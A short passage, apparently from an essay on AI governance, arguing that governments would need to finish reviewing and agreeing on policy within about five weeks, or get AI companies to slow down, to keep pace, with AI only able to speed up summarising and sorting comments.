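Even an instant study would come more than two months too late. AI could save some of the six months by summarising the report for officials and sorting public comments. But ministers would still have to persuade their colleagues, and governments would have to persuade each other. To be ready in time, governments would have to finish all this in about five weeks or get the companies to slow down.
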